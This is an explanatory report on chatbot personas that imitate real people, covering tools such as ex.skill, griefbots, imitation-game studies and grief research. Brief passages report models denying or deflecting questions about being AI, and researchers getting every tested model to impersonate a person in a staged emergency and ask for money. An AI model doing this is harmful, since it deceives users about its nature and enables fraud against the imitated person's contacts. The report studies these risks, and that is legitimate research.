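# AI companions that imitate real people: ex-partners, celebrities and the dead

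## What these companions are and who is involved

An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to for friendship, comfort or romance. Most companions are invented characters, but some imitate a real person, such as a former partner, a celebrity or a relative who has died. Someone gives a language model that person's messages or a description of the person, and the model generates the companion's replies.

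People use these companions in very different circumstances. In 2026 a woman in China, eighteen months after a break-up, found an open-source tool for imitating ex-partners and exported her chat history with her former boyfriend. The chatbot she made from it called her by a nickname that only he had used, according to 凤凰网's news feature *分手后最狠的一招* (roughly, "the harshest move after a break-up", 2026). On Character.AI, a site where users build chatbots for themselves and each other, a fan of the rock band blink-182 has an ongoing story in which the band are the fan's adoptive family, according to a post quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026). Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed a forty-year-old woman who had spent three months talking to a chatbot of her late father. When it sounded wrong, she corrected it, saying, "Dad, you never used to talk to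 me this way."

A persona is a chatbot character that imitates a real individual and has a fixed way of speaking and behaving. That individual is the imitated person, and whoever sets up the persona is its maker. A persona of someone who has died is a griefbot, which researchers also call a deadbot, deathbot or generative ghost. Most personas use a first-person mode, speaking as the imitated person ("I miss you"). Others use a third-person mode, talking about the imitated person ("she loved tulips").

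### Personas, fictional characters, deepfakes and clones

Character.AI's most popular chatbots come from anime and video games. Levi Ackerman, a soldier from an anime series, had 286 million chats when Lee and Joseph collected their data for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (2025). While a bad imitation of Levi annoys his fans, an imitation of an ex-boyfriend, whether bad or very good, involves a real man who has a reputation and who wrote the private messages it draws on for one reader. Fans do blur the distinction between fictional characters and real people by writing fiction about the latter, such as stories about being adopted by blink-182, and they did so long before chatbots.

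A deepfake also imitates a real person, but it is a finished recording. In 2025 the family of Christopher Pelkey, a man killed in a road-rage incident in Arizona, used AI to make a video in which he appears to address the court at his killer's sentencing. Nobody in the courtroom could ask the video questions. The same year the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI recreation of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, and it answered him. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) discusses both cases. Someone settled the text of the Pelkey video before the judge saw it, but nobody wrote the Oliver persona's answers in advance. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) uses the word "generative" because such systems produce new content rather than only repeating what the person said in life. A persona can therefore speak as someone while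 saying things that neither that person nor the maker ever thought of. The techniques overlap, because a persona may have a cloned voice or a moving face, and some products combine features of both. For example, the Californian company StoryFile lets people ask questions of a dead person's video, but the answers are clips that the person recorded while alive.

In a self-made clone, the imitated person and the maker are the same. In *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?*, Nieto McAvoy (2025) describes how she and her colleagues uploaded their own videos, messages and voice notes to several memorial services, then talked to the "digital doubles" the services made. People who clone themselves choose what material to include, and that choice still shapes the clone after they die, when it becomes a griefbot. The company Eternos, for example, built an interactive version of a terminally ill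 man while he was alive, for his family to use after his death.

### How a language model takes on a character

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, based on patterns in a huge body of human writing. Jason Rohrer, the game designer behind an early persona service called Project December, said of its underlying model in an interview on CodeNewbie that "all it does is complete text." Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, trace the human feel of companion chatbots mainly to this way of generating language. The chatbots may therefore seem human even where the developer did not design them to.

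The software creates a persona by placing a description in front of the conversation it sends to a language model. Suppose a daughter writes that her father drove a bus, answered in few words and called her "kiddo", and then types that she has passed her exam. The model receives the description and her message as one document and continues it. The most likely continuation is a short, gruff line of congratulation with "kiddo" in it. The software repeats this at every turn, keeping the description at the top and adding new messages beneath it.

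The father himself has no part in this process. The description usually covers very little of his life, and where it has gaps, the model relies on what it has learned about fathers, bus drivers and text messages in general. In Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*, Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies the digital afterlife industry, described the task as a prediction: "How would that person react in this particular moment".

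Character.AI gives makers a field of up to 32,000 characters for defining a chatbot, but only 4% of the chatbots that Lee and Joseph collected had any text in it. A third had the shorter description of up to 500 characters. Many makers wrote little more than a name, a subtitle and an opening line. The model may still imitate a famous singer fairly well, since its training text probably contains interviews and fan writing. It is likely to have almost no information about a private person beyond what the maker supplies.

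The model's default behaviour also shows through the persona. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds, had models play the characters, and compared each character's choices with those the same model made without the persona. In three out of four decisions, the model's default choice was already one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the default was to hold back when the character would have pressed on. These were characters from stories, so the figure can't be applied directly to imitations of real people. The result does fit a remark from a user of an AI ex, quoted by 凤凰网, that the tone was very close to the real person's but the AI was easier to win round.

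A model playing a human character still has information about what it is. In tests for *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B often took on a human role when prompted to, but tended to admit to being a language model when asked directly. After researchers steered it away from its default assistant character by intervening inside the model, it could deny this outright. So whether a persona admits to being a machine depends on how far the model has moved from that default, as well as on the maker's instructions.

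### From a memorial bot to a consumer product

On 28 November 2015 a car killed Roman Mazurenko, a Belarusian entrepreneur in his early thirties, in Moscow. His friend Eugenia Kuyda was developing a messaging app called Luka. According to the philosopher Sisto's *Chatting With the Dead*, she asked Mazurenko's friends and relatives for his messages to them, received several thousand, and removed what was too personal. She then built a bot that texted like him, with help from computer scientists she knew. Mazurenko's mother told the journalist Casey Newton, whose story Longreads (2016) excerpted, that reading her son's thoughts on various subjects was helping her get to know him better and gave "the illusion that he's here now."

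Other bereaved people heard about the bot and wanted one too, which led to Replika. The first version was closer to a clone that users made of themselves than to a griefbot. It learned the user's phrases, emojis and jokes to "become you", as WNYC's *Talking to Myself* (2017) put it. Replika later became the invented friend or partner that most people now associate with the name.

Over the same months an American journalist, James Vlahos, was working on something similar with the cooperation of his father, John. After John was diagnosed with lung cancer in April 2016, the two recorded twelve 90-minute conversations, which James at first planned to turn into a book. He fed the transcripts, 91,970 words in all, into PullString, a program for writing dialogue for toys and other fictional characters, and called the result the Dadbot. It later grew into a company, HereAfter AI, whose customers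 ask a relative questions and hear answers in that person's recorded voice, as *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) describes.

Unlike these first bots, Project December didn't need a programmer for each character. It ran on a large language model, so anyone could describe a character, real or fictional, and start typing. It made headlines in 2021 when Joshua Barbeau used it to talk to a simulation of his fiancée, eight years after her death. The site relied on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, and OpenAI temporarily cut off its access, citing concern about bots that mimic real people without their consent. Project December switched to its own models, and Spitale and Germani found it still inviting customers to "simulate the dead" for a small fee. Meanwhile, startups in China were selling simple moving and speaking avatars of dead relatives for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars.

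Character.AI brought these companions to many more people, who no longer had to make their own. A fan could build a persona of a star in minutes and leave it on the site for strangers to use. By October 2024 more than 20 million people used the site each month, and by one estimate over half of them were 24 or younger. In November 2025 the company barred minors from open-ended chat.

In 2026 the practice spread to ex-partners. Zhang's *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating* reported that young people in China had begun feeding chat logs, social media posts and photos into a tool called ex.skill, then adding memories of trips, eating habits and old arguments to improve the likeness. The tool's developer had first wanted to talk to her dead grandmother. Companies also continued to make griefbots. In July, CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts"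 of deceased loved ones* described startups that work from emails, photos and voice recordings. In China, however, Fortune (2026) reported in August that companion services were closing as regulation tightened.

### Who is involved, and who is missing

Up to six parties have a stake in a persona: the imitated person, that person's relatives if he or she is dead, the maker, the user, the platform that runs the app or website, and the developer of the language model that produces the words. The last two are often the same company, but they need separate names because a model developer can have power over a persona on somebody else's site. OpenAI, for example, could shut down a persona on Project December.

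*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) uses different terms for the people involved in bots of the dead: the data donor, whose data goes into the bot; the data recipient, who holds that data after the death; and the service interactant, who talks to the bot. These terms are useful because they distinguish holding someone's messages from having any say over them. But "donor" suggests a gift, so it fits John Vlahos, who sat for the recordings, much better than it fits a man whose ex-girlfriend has exported their chats.

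One person often fills several roles, as the best-documented cases show.

| Imitated person | Maker | Who talked to the persona | Did the imitated person take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Mazurenko | Eugenia Kuyda, a friend | Kuyda, his mother, other friends | No |
| John Vlahos | James Vlahos, his son | James and James's own son | Yes, in twelve recorded conversations |
| Joshua Barbeau's fiancée | Barbeau | Barbeau | No |
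| Joaquin Oliver | His parents | His parents, then Jim Acosta on television | No |
| An ex-boyfriend in China | His former girlfriend | The same woman | No |

When the imitated person is a private individual, the user tends to be the maker too. All 26 people in Li and Lan's study had shaped their griefbots themselves, by choosing what to enter and then correcting the replies. Twenty of them used a general-purpose assistant such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, alone or alongside another app. A griefbot can therefore exist inside an assistant whose operator never offered one and may not know it is there. The sample was small and recruited from Chinese social media, so the proportion using general-purpose assistants can't be generalized to the wider population.

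Relatives of the imitated person can be makers, users or neither. Oliver's parents were makers and Mazurenko's mother was a user. The parents of the late singer Qiao Renliang were neither, and they objected when fans made an AI avatar of him without asking them. Relatives may not even know, as when a Character.AI persona of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered American teenager, appeared without her family's agreement. The imitated person is the only party who doesn't have to be involved. The dead cannot be asked, and nothing in the process requires the maker to tell a living ex-partner or singer.

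### How many people use them

The best figures are for celebrities. Lee and Joseph collected public chatbots from Character.AI between July 2024 and January 2025 and sorted about 2.1 million English-language ones by the names in their opening lines. Among chats with characters tied to a fandom, 6.6% involved members of K-pop bands, 2.4% other celebrities (many of them YouTubers) and 1.1% athletes. Together, these three groups account for 2.2 billion chats.

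The number counts chats, and one fan can account for hundreds of them. The sorting relied on names, so it may have included some characters that mention a celebrity in their opening line but don't play one. It also left out private chatbots and those in languages other than English. The method could only recognise names that appeared in more than 25 greetings, so it would have missed a chatbot imitating someone's ex-boyfriend.

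No reliable figure exists for how many people use griefbots worldwide, or for how many have made a persona of a former partner. Much of this happens in private chats with general-purpose assistants, where outside researchers cannot count it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* examined 22,374 Reddit posts about Character.AI and found that 235, or 1.05%, dealt with chatbots of a dead person or a dead pet. That measures what people discuss on a forum rather than how many use griefbots. A language model also did the final sorting, and it agreed only moderately with human coders on the group of themes that includes this one. One Chinese engineer said he had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" with their dead for the annual Tomb-Sweeping Festival, but he was counting his own customers.

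## How a persona is built and how closely it resembles the person

A fan can set up a persona with a few lines of description. People who want a close imitation of someone they know usually collect what the person wrote and have a language model turn it into a longer description. Some also let the model search old messages, train a model on the person's words, or give the persona a voice and a face.

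The first steps in building a persona are easiest to see in ex.skill, the Chinese tool for imitating former partners. It grew out of an office tool, colleague.skill. A "skill" is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can load for a particular job. Anthropic introduced the format for its Claude models in late 2025, and Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other labs adopted it, according to The World of Chinese's *Social Chinese* (2026). In late March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, built colleague.skill, which writes such instructions about a co-worker. He wanted to preserve his team's institutional memory, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). Zhou called it a whim and built it in under four hours, Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post.

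The tool soon spread beyond the office. Its technical report, *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes separate settings for colleagues, celebrities and relationships. In August the project was renamed Distilly, and by then more than 20,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it, according to CodeKK's *colleague-skill*, a copy of the project's introductory page.

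### Gathering the traces

Users can give ex.skill chats, posts, photos and memories of an ex, but none of these is required, according to *Ex-Partner.skill*, the project's introductory page. A persona can therefore be based on thousands of the ex's messages or only on the user's description of them. The tool takes only the dates and places stored in photo files, not the images themselves, and uses them to help build a timeline of the relationship.

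Distilly's developers advise makers of relationship personas to prefer a full chat history to letters, posts or other people's descriptions. They say the history should cover a long period and ideally include both quarrels and reconciliations. But even a complete chat log contains little of what two people said in person. If a couple argued only in person, the log will not show how they argued, so the persona is likely to be too agreeable.

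A blogger who compared six of these projects, davidlxu (2026), in *Distilling Persons into Agents*, concluded that source material limits all of them. Public figures have biographers and long interviews, and a few private people have unusually well-recorded lives, but most people have neither. Most have never exported a chat log either, though that may matter less from now on. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple Messages, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who are you?*

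Using more of a person's messages makes the imitation closer, up to a point. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 72,652 private messages that one volunteer had written over ten years. They gave their system the most recent year, then the most recent two, and so on, and measured how much wording its replies shared with the volunteer's real ones. The overlap grew until the system had about eight years of messages, then levelled off and declined slightly at the end. They attribute this to old messages diluting the recent ones. Texts someone sent at nineteen may be poor evidence of how they write at thirty.

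### Turning messages into a description

A language model reads the collected material and writes two documents. In colleague.skill, one covers how the person works and the other how they talk and behave. The ex.skill version replaces the work document with a relationship memory containing shared experiences, places the couple went, private jokes, typical fights and a timeline. The behaviour document has five layers: hard rules, identity, speech style, emotional patterns, and conduct in the relationship. Makers can also choose ready-made labels such as "anxious" attachment, "night owl" or "leaves on read". To answer a message, the model takes the attitude of its reply from the behaviour document and the facts from the memory document, and writes in the person's style.

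Three of the projects that davidlxu compared use nearly the same five layers. One of these is ex.skill, whose developers acknowledge that they took its architecture from colleague.skill. This is a simpler explanation for its layers than the one davidlxu suspected, that the projects had independently found the minimum description of a person.

The finished skill is short, often a few hundred lines of text for a relationship of several years. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of writing such files, one adapted from colleague.skill. They invented 50 people, each with a background, a personality and a way of speaking, and generated 2,500 conversations between these people and an AI assistant. They then turned the conversations into skills and used a language model to check how much of each original profile the skill contained. The skills strongly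 reflected communication style, personality and facts about the person's life. But the test was easier than working from real messages, because a model had written the conversations under instructions to let each profile show in both the topic and the phrasing. Real people's messages don't all reflect their personality, and many just say "ok" or "on my way".

Compression can also turn a tendency into a rule. If a man sometimes gave one-word answers late at night, his description may say that he gives one-word answers at night, and the persona will do it every time. A persona can make up details too. In a sample conversation on ex.skill's introductory page, the user asks about a first date, and the persona recalls the terrible pasta and adds that the restaurant has since closed. A model can generate that last detail even if no message supports it, and the user may have no way to tell whether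 it is made up.

Users can correct the persona by telling it, for example, "They wouldn't say that". The colleague.skill software stores a correction about behaviour as a record of the situation, the wrong response and the right one, and it keeps the earlier version in case the user wants to go back. Corrections move the persona towards what the user believes about the person. That belief may be well founded, since a woman who lived with someone for six years knows a great deal that his messages leave out, but it may also be wishful. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections "can also encode editor bias", and davidlxu asks how anyone would know that the skill still matches the person "and not the persona the author wished the person were". Neither ex.skill nor colleague.skill includes a way to check. Zhou and colleagues state that they do not claim their skills faithfully reproduce anyone.

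### Retrieval

The model cannot use details that a written summary leaves out. Retrieval avoids this problem by keeping the original messages. The software cuts the archive into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. When the user writes, the software converts the current conversation in the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the prompt. If a daughter mentions a driving test, the model might receive the texts her father sent before her brother's test and could draw on their content and tone.

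Standard retrieval finds passages that resemble the conversation, which are not always the ones a person would have remembered. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found that it often returned memories that were outdated or lacked the context needed to make sense of them. In their layered alternative, a model summarised individual conversations, grouped related summaries, and then wrote general headings such as "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)". During a chat, a second model scanned the headings, opened the promising ones and passed up to seven memories to the model playing the person.

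With the layered system, judges found the imitation more human on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday, but slightly less human on general ones, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The model sometimes brought up remembered details that didn't fit the conversation.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas retrieval only adds text to its input. Each training example pairs a conversation up to a certain point with the message the person actually sent next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that message more likely. After thousands of examples, the model has picked up the person's usual message length, punctuation and slang without anyone having to describe them.

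Shi and colleagues compared this with prompting in a large experiment. They imitated twelve people and recruited 114 judges who knew them. Each judge chatted for three minutes with either the real person or an imitation, then decided which it was. All but one of the imitations had some form of memory. The prompted models also received a sample of 15 to 38 of the person's messages.

| What the judge was chatting with | Chats in which the judge believed it was the person |
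|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on the full message history, with layered memory | 44.4% |
| The same model without memory | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on 4,000 examples, with layered memory | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on 500 examples, with layered memory | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with layered memory | 25.0% |
| o1, prompted, with layered memory | 12.5% |
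| GPT-4o, prompted, with layered memory | 5.4% |

Judges took the real person for a machine in about three chats out of ten, so the right benchmark for the best imitation is 70.5%, not 100%. Training on the full history clearly beat prompting, even though the trained model was small and cost less than five dollars in computing to train. The gap between 44.4% and 42.1% is too small, given the number of chats, to show that memory helped the model pass.

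The prompted models were too polished and far too enthusiastic, and GPT-4o and o1 barely picked up the person's tone. The fine-tuned models matched the tone but jumped to new topics or reversed an opinion halfway through a conversation. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Real messages often refer to events outside the chat. For example, "it's here" makes sense to someone waiting for a parcel. A model trained on thousands of such messages learns to mention things without any context.

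Guo and colleagues compared the methods on a single person and had friends rank the answers. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing matter, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best, beating retrieval alone in 69% of direct comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%.

One of their examples shows the limits of both fine-tuning and retrieval. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model answered briefly, in a suitable tone, that it liked mysteries and science fiction. The retrieval model named action and fantasy, citing *The Lord of the Rings*. The combined system gave a short, natural reply, "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar." The answers differ about the same person's taste, and the most natural-sounding one is not necessarily accurate.

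Ordinary users of ex.skill give the description to a much larger general-purpose model instead of fine-tuning one, so their personas are closer to the prompted ones in the table. The table may understate what those personas can do now, because all its models date from 2024 and the prompted ones were given only a short sample of messages.

### Adding a voice or a face

When a persona speaks, a language model still writes the reply as text, and a separate speech model reads it aloud. The speech model has learned how voices vary from recordings of many people. Given a recording of the imitated person, it can reproduce their pitch, timbre and accent in sentences they never said. With current tools, that recording can be less than a minute long. To add a face, an animation model takes a photograph or video of the person and moves the lips and head to match the audio.

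A short recording captures one mood, so a voice clone made from a birthday greeting may sound cheerful while it talks about a funeral, and one made from a voicemail may keep the flat, hurried delivery of someone leaving a message. The clone also reproduces any poor sound quality in the recording. Unless the recording includes an example of how the person paused before bad news, the speech model reads such a sentence the way people generally do.

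Adding a voice and face makes a persona's text more lifelike, including the parts the model invented, but no more accurate about the person's views or memories. HereAfter AI avoids this problem by using real recordings, though its persona can then answer only what the person answered in life. The experiments in this section all used text, so they don't show how much a cloned voice would change the judges' opinions.

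### The Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto and colleagues documented in unusual detail a persona that imitated the paper's lead author, and tested it on people who knew him. His archive contained 434,085 messages sent between 2013 and 2024 on six platforms, including Facebook Messenger, iMessage and Tinder. He had written 39% of them. The archive also involved 2,949 other people, including friends, colleagues and former partners, who had not explicitly agreed to this use of their conversations. He removed sensitive conversations and replaced names with codes before the messages left his device, and he destroyed the archive at the end of the study.

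He also took a 120-question personality test, described his own writing habits, and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography. The system used no fine-tuning. For each reply, it retrieved the 50 passages from the archive that best matched the current chat and combined them with the other material in a prompt of about 31,000 tokens, including about 25,000 for old messages, 3,300 for the autobiography and about 1,500 for instructions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote the reply, and the software paused before releasing it at a human typing speed.

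The test was a version of Alan Turing's imitation game for people who know each other. A judge chatted for up to ten minutes with two players and had to say which was a particular friend. One player was that friend and behaved naturally, while the other pretended to be him. They discussed a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbade personal questions that would immediately identify the friend.

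The researchers first ran the game with people only. In 30 rounds, judges picked the right person 17 times, which is close to chance. Those who chose wrong were still 72% confident on average.

They then brought in the AI without telling the players. The judges were twenty friends and colleagues of the lead author who had known him for two to thirteen years. In ten rounds, the AI took his place and competed against one of his friends, who was also imitating him. The judges chose the AI in seven. In twenty more games, the AI competed against the lead author himself, and the judges chose him in thirteen.

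There were too few rounds to show that the AI imitates him better than his friends do, or that its imitation is imperfect. If the judges had tossed a coin in every round, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would still turn up about 34% of the time, and one at least as uneven as thirteen to seven about 26% of the time. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%, which would have required nine of the ten rounds or fifteen of the twenty. The true rate at which judges prefer the AI to a friend could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

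The AI won 35% of its twenty games against the man, whereas a perfect double would win half. With so few games, that result is compatible with both a near-perfect imitation and a clearly inferior one, so failing to beat chance does not show that the AI was indistinguishable from him. The man was also playing two games at once in those rounds, which may have made him less like himself.

The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores. When asked directly, six of the twenty participants said they had suspected an AI. Judges noticed that the system had the man's habits but overdid them. It used too many emojis and opened with "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. It also wrote "let's gooooo" early in a chat, when he usually saves it for the end. One judge called the player incompetent, expecting his friend to push back, but got no reaction. Another said the AI tried to sound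 like the man but didn't join in the task.

The system also made little use of shared memories. The man mentioned New Orleans, where he and one of the judges had been to a bachelor party, which helped the judge identify him. The AI received the same exchange but made no use of it. It seldom invented facts, but it brought up the Temple of Dendur, an exhibit in a New York museum, which left a judge wondering whether his friend had ever been to New York.

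The instructions may explain some of this. They told the model to stay on topic and not to state details it couldn't verify, which would discourage arguments and reminiscences. Removing names from the archive probably also made shared memories harder to use. But the model repeated itself even though the instructions forbade it. The lack of pushback also fits the restraint Zhang and colleagues found in models playing fictional characters.

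Nobody can repeat the study exactly, because Google has since retired Gemini 1.5 Pro. A current model might well do better. But the man this persona imitated had supplied his own autobiography and personality test, an advantage most personas lack. A woman building a persona of her ex, for example, has to write the autobiography and answer the test for him.

### Friends and strangers as judges

Whether an imitation succeeds depends heavily on who judges it. Guo and colleagues showed judges six answers to the same question, one from a volunteer and five from different systems, and asked them to rank the answers by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile covering work, education and basic demographics.

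The strangers often preferred a system's answers to the volunteer's own, and they ranked one system, which combined an untrained model with stored memories, significantly higher than the volunteer. The friends most often ranked the volunteer's real answers first, significantly ahead of the best system's. One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of small ones. The volunteer simply chose big cities, for the people and the experiences. Several systems gave answers in favor of both, which would be reasonable from someone else but not from this volunteer.

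The size of the gap between friends and strangers is uncertain because the study had only twelve judges and one volunteer. The statistical tests also treat every ranking as independent, although each judge made dozens. The direction of the gap is easy to believe, since strangers can judge only whether an answer fits the profile.

Being close to someone, however, doesn't always mean knowing how they text. A mother who speaks to her son by phone every Sunday may know him better than anyone and still have little idea how he types. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, close friends and even siblings had trouble spotting the imitation if they rarely texted the person. Frequent texting and experience with AI helped.

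Judges' success also depends on what they may ask. In Shi and colleagues' study, judges who brought up the recent Super Bowl halftime show or asked where the person was at that moment consistently exposed the AI. Asking outright whether it was an AI did not work, because the models stayed in character and deflected. The Personal Imitation Game was easier for the AI in this respect, because it banned the most revealing personal questions and kept players to set topics. In its human-only rounds, judges could hardly tell two of their own friends apart, which also suggests that the rules made the test easier to pass.

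All of these judges were looking for an impostor. In ordinary life, people tend to assume that a message comes from its apparent sender, so an imitation that friends would catch in an experiment could go unnoticed in a family chat. Shi and colleagues eventually got every model they tested to play the imitated person in a made-up emergency and ask for money.

### Predicting what someone would say

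A user who asks a persona of her late father whether she should sell the house wants to know what he would have said. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of this kind of prediction. The researchers built "digital twins" of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. A language model received all of one person's answers and then answered new questions as that person. The real people answered the same new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on topics ranging from sharing news articles to hiring algorithms.

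One way to score a twin is by how close its answer comes to the person's. If the person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83. On average the twins scored 0.75, compared with 0.63 for random answers. A model with no information about the person scored 0.73, so most of the twins' apparent accuracy came from predicting how people in general answer. A model given only fourteen demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, did as well as the full twins.

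Correlation is a stricter test because it measures how well the twins capture what sets one person apart from another. If the people who are most willing to share an article have the twins that are most willing to share it, the correlation is close to 1, and if there is no relationship, it is 0. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins built from demographics alone. Peng and colleagues compare the 0.20 figure to the correlation between height and intelligence. Squaring it suggests that the twins captured roughly 4% of the differences between people. The twins also relied on stereotypes, differed too little from one another, and reasoned more consistently than people do.

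An earlier study by Park and colleagues seemed far more encouraging. Their twins, built from two-hour interviews, matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. The study also reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues found, but calculated it across all the questions for one person. Nearly everyone prefers a holiday to a visit to the dentist, so a twin can rank those two correctly without any information about the person. Peng and colleagues calculated their correlation across people for one question at a time, so knowing what most people prefer doesn't help.

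Their figure does not apply directly to an ex-partner persona or a griefbot, because messages are a different kind of evidence from survey answers, and a message archive sometimes contains the person's view outright. If a father wrote three times that he would never sell the house, retrieval can find those messages. If he never mentioned the subject, the persona has to infer his view from everything else, which the twins did poorly.

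A persona can seem human without being faithful to the particular person it imitates. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) separates these two qualities and points out that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse each provide a different test of faithfulness.

A persona can resemble a person by sounding like them. Current methods can achieve this fairly well from a modest number of messages, although they tend to exaggerate the person's style. Users can judge for themselves whether the persona sounds like the person, and those who build their own can keep correcting it until it does.

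Fooling people who know the person is harder, and most of these experiments measured this. It matters a great deal when someone sends messages in another person's name, but much less to a woman talking to a persona of her ex, because she set it up and knows it is software. She cannot infer from a 44% pass rate whether she will find the persona convincing, let alone whether it will do her any good.

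Predicting what a person would say is a separate skill from sounding like them, and nobody can check the prediction without the person's own answer. Even one answer isn't enough, because people respond differently from day to day. Brunet argues that a faithful clone should reproduce the range of things someone might say, in the right proportions, but a message archive usually records only one reply to each situation. A user could ask a living ex for his view, but has no way to check the persona of a dead father. If his daughter trusts its advice about the house because it sounds so much like him, she is mistaking a similar style for evidence that he would have given the same advice.

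## What griefbots do to mourners

A griefbot can comfort a mourner even if it is a poor guide to what the dead person thought, but it is harder to say whether the comfort helps them grieve. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether mourners should maintain a bond with the dead, and that disagreement now extends to griefbots. The few studies of griefbot users are small. Most participants said the griefbot had comforted them, but none of the studies followed mourners over time.

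### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

In their 1996 book *Continuing Bonds*, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued that mourners commonly keep a relationship with the dead, but that its form changes. A widow may ask herself what her husband would have done about a leaking roof, or tell his photograph about her day. Their theory challenged an older view that mourners recover by detaching themselves from the person who died.

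*The impact of continuing bonds following bereavement* (Hewson, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) reviews 79 studies of mourners' continuing bonds with the dead, covering about 13,366 bereaved adults. The bonds comforted most people. Some mourners who sensed or heard the dead person used the experience to say goodbye, ask forgiveness or get help with a practical problem. Many kept quiet about these experiences because they feared others would think them mentally ill.

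The opposing worry draws on attachment theory, which concerns how people seek closeness to those they depend on. A mourner who keeps looking for the dead person in the outside world may be avoiding the loss, which may prolong the grief. Researchers therefore distinguish internalised bonds, such as memories and values that the mourner carries, from externalised ones, such as hearing the dead person's voice in the room. Hewson and colleagues found that externalised bonds were more often associated with distress, post-traumatic symptoms and complicated grief. A griefbot seems to be an externalised bond, because it is outside the mourner's head and can reply to them in a way that a photograph can't.

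Critics most fear that mourners will develop prolonged grief disorder. Both of the main diagnostic manuals adopted the diagnosis in 2022, according to Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy*. The symptoms, which include intense yearning and emotional numbness, must last at least six months under the World Health Organization's manual and twelve under the American one. They must also cause serious distress or disrupt daily life, and exceed the norms of the person's culture or religion. About 10% of bereaved people develop the disorder, according to Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023), in *The "Conversation" about Loss*.

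These two accounts lead to different predictions. If griefbots work like other comforting bonds, mourners should be able to tell the bot what they had left unsaid and then get on with life, perhaps returning on an anniversary. If griefbots keep an external relationship going, each reply should renew the mourner's yearning, and a year later users should be more likely than similar non-users to still be preoccupied with the death.

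The dual-process model, a third theory of grief, suggests that how often a mourner uses a griefbot matters. In this model, healthy mourners move back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives. They might cry over old letters one day and learn to do the household accounts the next. Talking to a griefbot now and then could be part of facing the loss, but talking to it every evening could crowd out the rebuilding.

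Most existing research on bonds with the dead measured people only once, so it can't settle whether those bonds worsen grief. Severe grief may instead make someone more likely to hear a dead husband's voice. One study in the review followed mourners over time. Those who sensed the dead person were lonelier and had more prolonged grief at six months than those who did not, but by eighteen months distress had fallen along a similar path in both groups.

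A griefbot is an unusual external bond because the people who type to it generally know that it is software, whereas the research on externalised bonds concerns hallucinations and illusions. Hatherley and colleagues describe this as make-believe, and compare the griefbot to an improvising actor who has studied a character sketch. Joshua Barbeau said of the simulation of his fiancée, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica," but added that emotions aren't intellectual. Users can also lose sight of the pretence. Rebecca Nolan was building a chatbot of her late father when she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her hoped that if it worked she wouldn't have to lose her mother too.

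Even if a griefbot helps a mourner, the bond may not be with the dead person. *Continuing Bonds* was about a mourner and someone who had died. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) points out that a commercial griefbot adds a provider, with its own subscription terms and moderation rules. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* goes further and argues that a relationship with a chatbot cannot continue the old one, because a person cannot persist as a language model. The chatbot might still give advice, company and support, but the comfort would come from a new relationship, and research on bonds with the dead would be weaker evidence that this relationship is safe.

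### Early users

In an early study, Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, whom they found through social media and chatbot forums. Four had set up a simulation of the dead person, three with Project December and one with software he had customised himself. A fifth used Replika partly as a stand-in for his half-sister. The others used Replika as a friend or a romantic partner.

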